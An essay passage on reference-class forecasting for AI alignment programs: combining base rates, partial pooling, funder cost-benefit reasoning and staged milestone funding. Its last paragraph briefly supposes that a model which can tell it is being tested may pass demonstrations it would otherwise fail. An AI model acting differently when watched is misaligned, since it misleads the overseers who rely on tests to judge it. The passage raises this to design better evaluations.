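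The classes also have to be about the same question. In the 1970s the music company EMI entered the medical market with the CT scanner, which later won its researcher Godfrey Hounsfield a Nobel Prize. Competitors with established sales networks overtook EMI, which lost money and left the market. The scanner was a success in the class of medical inventions, but EMI was a failure in the class of companies entering an unfamiliar market. To estimate the chance that EMI would profit, a forecaster would have multiplied the chance that the scanner would work by the chance that a newcomer could sell it. An alignment program may likewise need a method that works and developers who adopt it. If those chances are 20% and 30%, the program's chance is 6%, while averaging them would give a meaningless 25%.

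Sometimes the rates from two reference classes should be added. In 2020, forecasters on the website Metaculus disagreed about whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on January 1, 2021 (she was). One took a base rate of 0.3% from death tables for American women aged 58, and argued that the evidence was too weak to justify raising it to 10%. Another thought death tables were the wrong starting point because most of the risk to such a prisoner wasn't from natural causes. Death tables and records of deaths in custody mostly measure different risks, so a sensible estimate is roughly the sum of the two rates.

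### Two ways to average

Suppose that, after all this, three classes remain that answer the same question and give an alignment program priors of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their ordinary average is 7.0%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The forecaster multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

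(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0136

Odds of 0.0136 are a probability of 1.3%. The two averages use the same three numbers but differ by a factor of more than five.

The ordinary average is right when exactly one of the classes fits the program and the forecaster doesn't know which. If the three classes are equally likely to be the right one, the program's chance is the average of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, or about 7%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the 20% class is correct. For instance, a forecaster might think alignment is either an engineering problem with a decent chance of success or a deep theoretical one with almost none. The average of the two rates then reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about which kind of problem it is.

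The geometric mean makes more sense when all three classes are rough measurements of a single quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The optimistic class is then probably an overestimate and the pessimistic one an underestimate, and the truth is likely to be between them on a logarithmic scale. If new evidence multiplies the odds from every class by the same amount, the forecaster also gets the same result whether they combine the estimates before or after updating on it. With an ordinary average, the order matters unless the forecaster also gives more weight to the classes that predicted the evidence better.

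The geometric mean is sensitive to very low priors. Lowering the smallest of the three priors from 0.1% to one in a million cuts the geometric mean to about 0.14% but leaves the ordinary average at 7.0%. A single class with no successes would make the geometric mean zero, so the forecaster should first adjust any zeros with something like Laplace's rule. The ordinary average is more sensitive to a prior that is too high. The 20% prior accounts for almost all of the average here, so if it comes from a list that omits most failures, the forecaster should correct or drop it before averaging.

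For an alignment moonshot, the choice between the ordinary average and the geometric mean depends on why the reference classes disagree. The ordinary average is better if the classes reflect different views of what kind of problem alignment is, and the geometric mean is better if they differ mostly because the samples are small and messy. Both reasons seem to apply to some extent, so 1.3% to 7.0% is a fair range to report.

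Neither method determines how much weight each class should get. One reader of *Multitudinous outside views* thought that some classes should count for less because they fit the case badly or duplicate others. Another offered $100 to anyone who could solve the weighting problem by the end of the following year, but doubted that anyone would. The post's writer doubted that weights were the answer, and thought a good causal model would usually make the exact choice of class less important.

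### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a partial answer to the weighting problem for classes that differ mainly in size. Treating every class separately gives the two ended alignment programs a success rate of 0%, which is absurd on so little evidence. Combining all the cases into one big class is no better, because the 9,704 drug programs would swamp everything else. Partial pooling is a compromise. It pulls each class's rate toward the average of all the classes, and it pulls small classes harder than large ones:

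adjusted rate = (n × class rate + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the class, and k is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in cases. For example, the overall rate might be 15% and k might be 20.

| Class | Cases | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended alignment programs | 2 | 0% | 14% |
| Presidents' technology goals | 14 | 29% | 21% |
| Drugs entering human trials | 9,704 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

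The estimate for drugs hardly changes, because there is plenty of data on them, while the estimate for alignment comes almost entirely from the other fields. The calculation works like the beta priors for a single class, except that the other classes now supply the prior.

The value of k depends on how much the true success rates differ between classes. It should be large if ambitious programs succeed at about the same rate in every field, so that each field's estimate relies heavily on data from the others, and small if the rates vary a lot, because data from other fields are then of little use. A k of 20 corresponds to true rates that typically differ from the 15% average by about 8 percentage points. A statistician can estimate k from the data when there are dozens of classes, but with only a handful the choice is mostly a guess.

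The method also assumes that there is no reason beforehand to expect one class to have a higher or lower success rate than the others. A hospital can pool its success rate for an operation with other hospitals' rates because it has no particular reason to expect to do better or worse. Someone who thinks alignment is plainly harder than getting a drug approved shouldn't accept the 14%. They could pool alignment only with attempts on problems that nobody knew to be solvable, which would give a much lower average. The three classes here also define success differently, so the adjusted rates are only as meaningful as the comparison between those definitions.

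In Muehlhauser's procedure, the forecaster combines the classes and then adjusts the result using what is known about the program itself. The size of the adjustment should depend on how reliable each estimate is. In GiveWell's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, an investor, Alice, compares three models of a friend's venture. Each model has its own expected value and degree of uncertainty, and a very broad outside view can serve as the prior.

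A similar approach works for probabilities, giving more weight to the less uncertain estimates. Suppose the outside view gives a program a 1% chance, with odds that are typically off by a factor of three, and the program's own staff give it 30%, with odds typically off by a factor of ten. Averaging the two estimates' log odds, weighted by the inverse of their squared uncertainties, gives 2%. If the staff's estimate were as reliable as the outside view, the answer would be 6%. Small programs with no forecasting record have probably not earned that much trust, and their odds may typically be off by more than a factor of ten.

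### How the choice affects a funder

In the 2013 debate about MIRI, Carl Shulman argued that odds of 1% or 0.1% don't rule out funding a program. He used what governments pay to track asteroids to show how much even a small reduction in risk is worth. In *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he adds that low odds are normal for worthwhile work. Most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, and most spending to stop the spread of nuclear weapons won't prevent a war.

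A program is worth its cost, compared with doing nothing, if

chance that it makes the difference > cost / value of success

Shulman put the world's annual output at $80 trillion. Suppose preventing a catastrophe is worth only one year of that output, which is surely too low. A $50 million program would then break even if it had a 1 in 1.6 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Even the lowest of the three priors, 0.1%, is about 1,600 times higher.

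Some people distrust this reasoning because anyone can claim a tiny chance of saving the world, so it seems to justify almost anything. One donor in the same discussion had understood Yudkowsky to reject multiplying a huge benefit by a small probability, and couldn't see why anyone should then give to MIRI unless its odds were good. The formula also leaves out the possibility of harm. If a program has a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of causing one, for instance by speeding up dangerous research, it makes catastrophe more likely overall. When the odds are this low, a funder needs to estimate the harm as carefully as the benefit.

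Funders also have limited budgets, so they have to compare a moonshot with the best alternative. Suppose that $50 million spent on monitoring AI models would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and that a successful moonshot costing the same would cut it by 20 points. The better choice then depends on how the funder averages the three classes. An ordinary average gives the moonshot a 7.0% chance of success and an expected cut of 1.4 points, well above the 0.5 from monitoring. A geometric mean gives it a 1.3% chance and an expected cut of about 0.3 points, which makes monitoring the better choice.

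The prior matters much less when a funder is choosing among moonshots of the same kind. If ten agendas start from the same low prior, doubling it roughly doubles the odds of each and doesn't change their ranking. The funder should then spend its time examining the evidence for each agenda. Debating reference classes is worthwhile when the money could go to a different kind of work.

Applicants have a reason to pick the class with the highest success rate. Courtney and colleagues warn that people naturally fixate on the analogy that best supports what they already want to do. Suppose the estimates from different classes scatter evenly around the true odds, with a typical error of a factor of ten. An applicant who looks at three classes and quotes the highest estimate will overstate the odds about sevenfold on average, and one who looks at five will overstate them about fourteenfold. This can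 happen without dishonesty, since every class is real and its rate may be correctly calculated. A critic who always quotes the lowest rate will tend to understate the odds.

If every applicant chooses their own reference class, the funder rewards whoever searched hardest for a favorable one. The simplest remedy is to publish a short list of classes before proposals arrive and apply all of them to every proposal. An applicant could still argue that a class doesn't fit, but would have to do so openly and give a reason.

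A funder who can't settle on a prior can pay for the work in stages. Suppose the program has an early milestone that 80% of eventual successes reach and only 8% of eventual failures do. Eventual successes are ten times as likely to reach it, so reaching it multiplies the odds of success by ten, while missing it divides them by 4.6. The table also includes a second, independent milestone with the same rates.

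| Prior | First milestone missed | First milestone reached | Both milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1.3% (geometric mean) | 0.3% | 12% | 58% |
| 7.0% (ordinary average) | 1.6% | 43% | 88% |
| 20% | 5% | 71% | 96% |

After one success, a funder who started at 20% thinks the program will probably work, while one who started at 1% still thinks it will probably fail. Both can be reasoning correctly. Once the program meets the second milestone, both give it at least even odds, and their original disagreement matters much less. If the first stage is cheap, they could both agree at the start to pay for it and to end the funding if the program misses the milestone.

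This only works if the milestone is hard for a failing program to reach. If 40% of failing programs also reach it, the odds only double, and a prior of 1% rises to 2%. A demonstration on a model that can tell it is being tested may be equally weak evidence, because a method that will later fail could easily pass. A funder can learn more by asking an outside critic to choose the test, or by keeping its details from the program until the day of the test.
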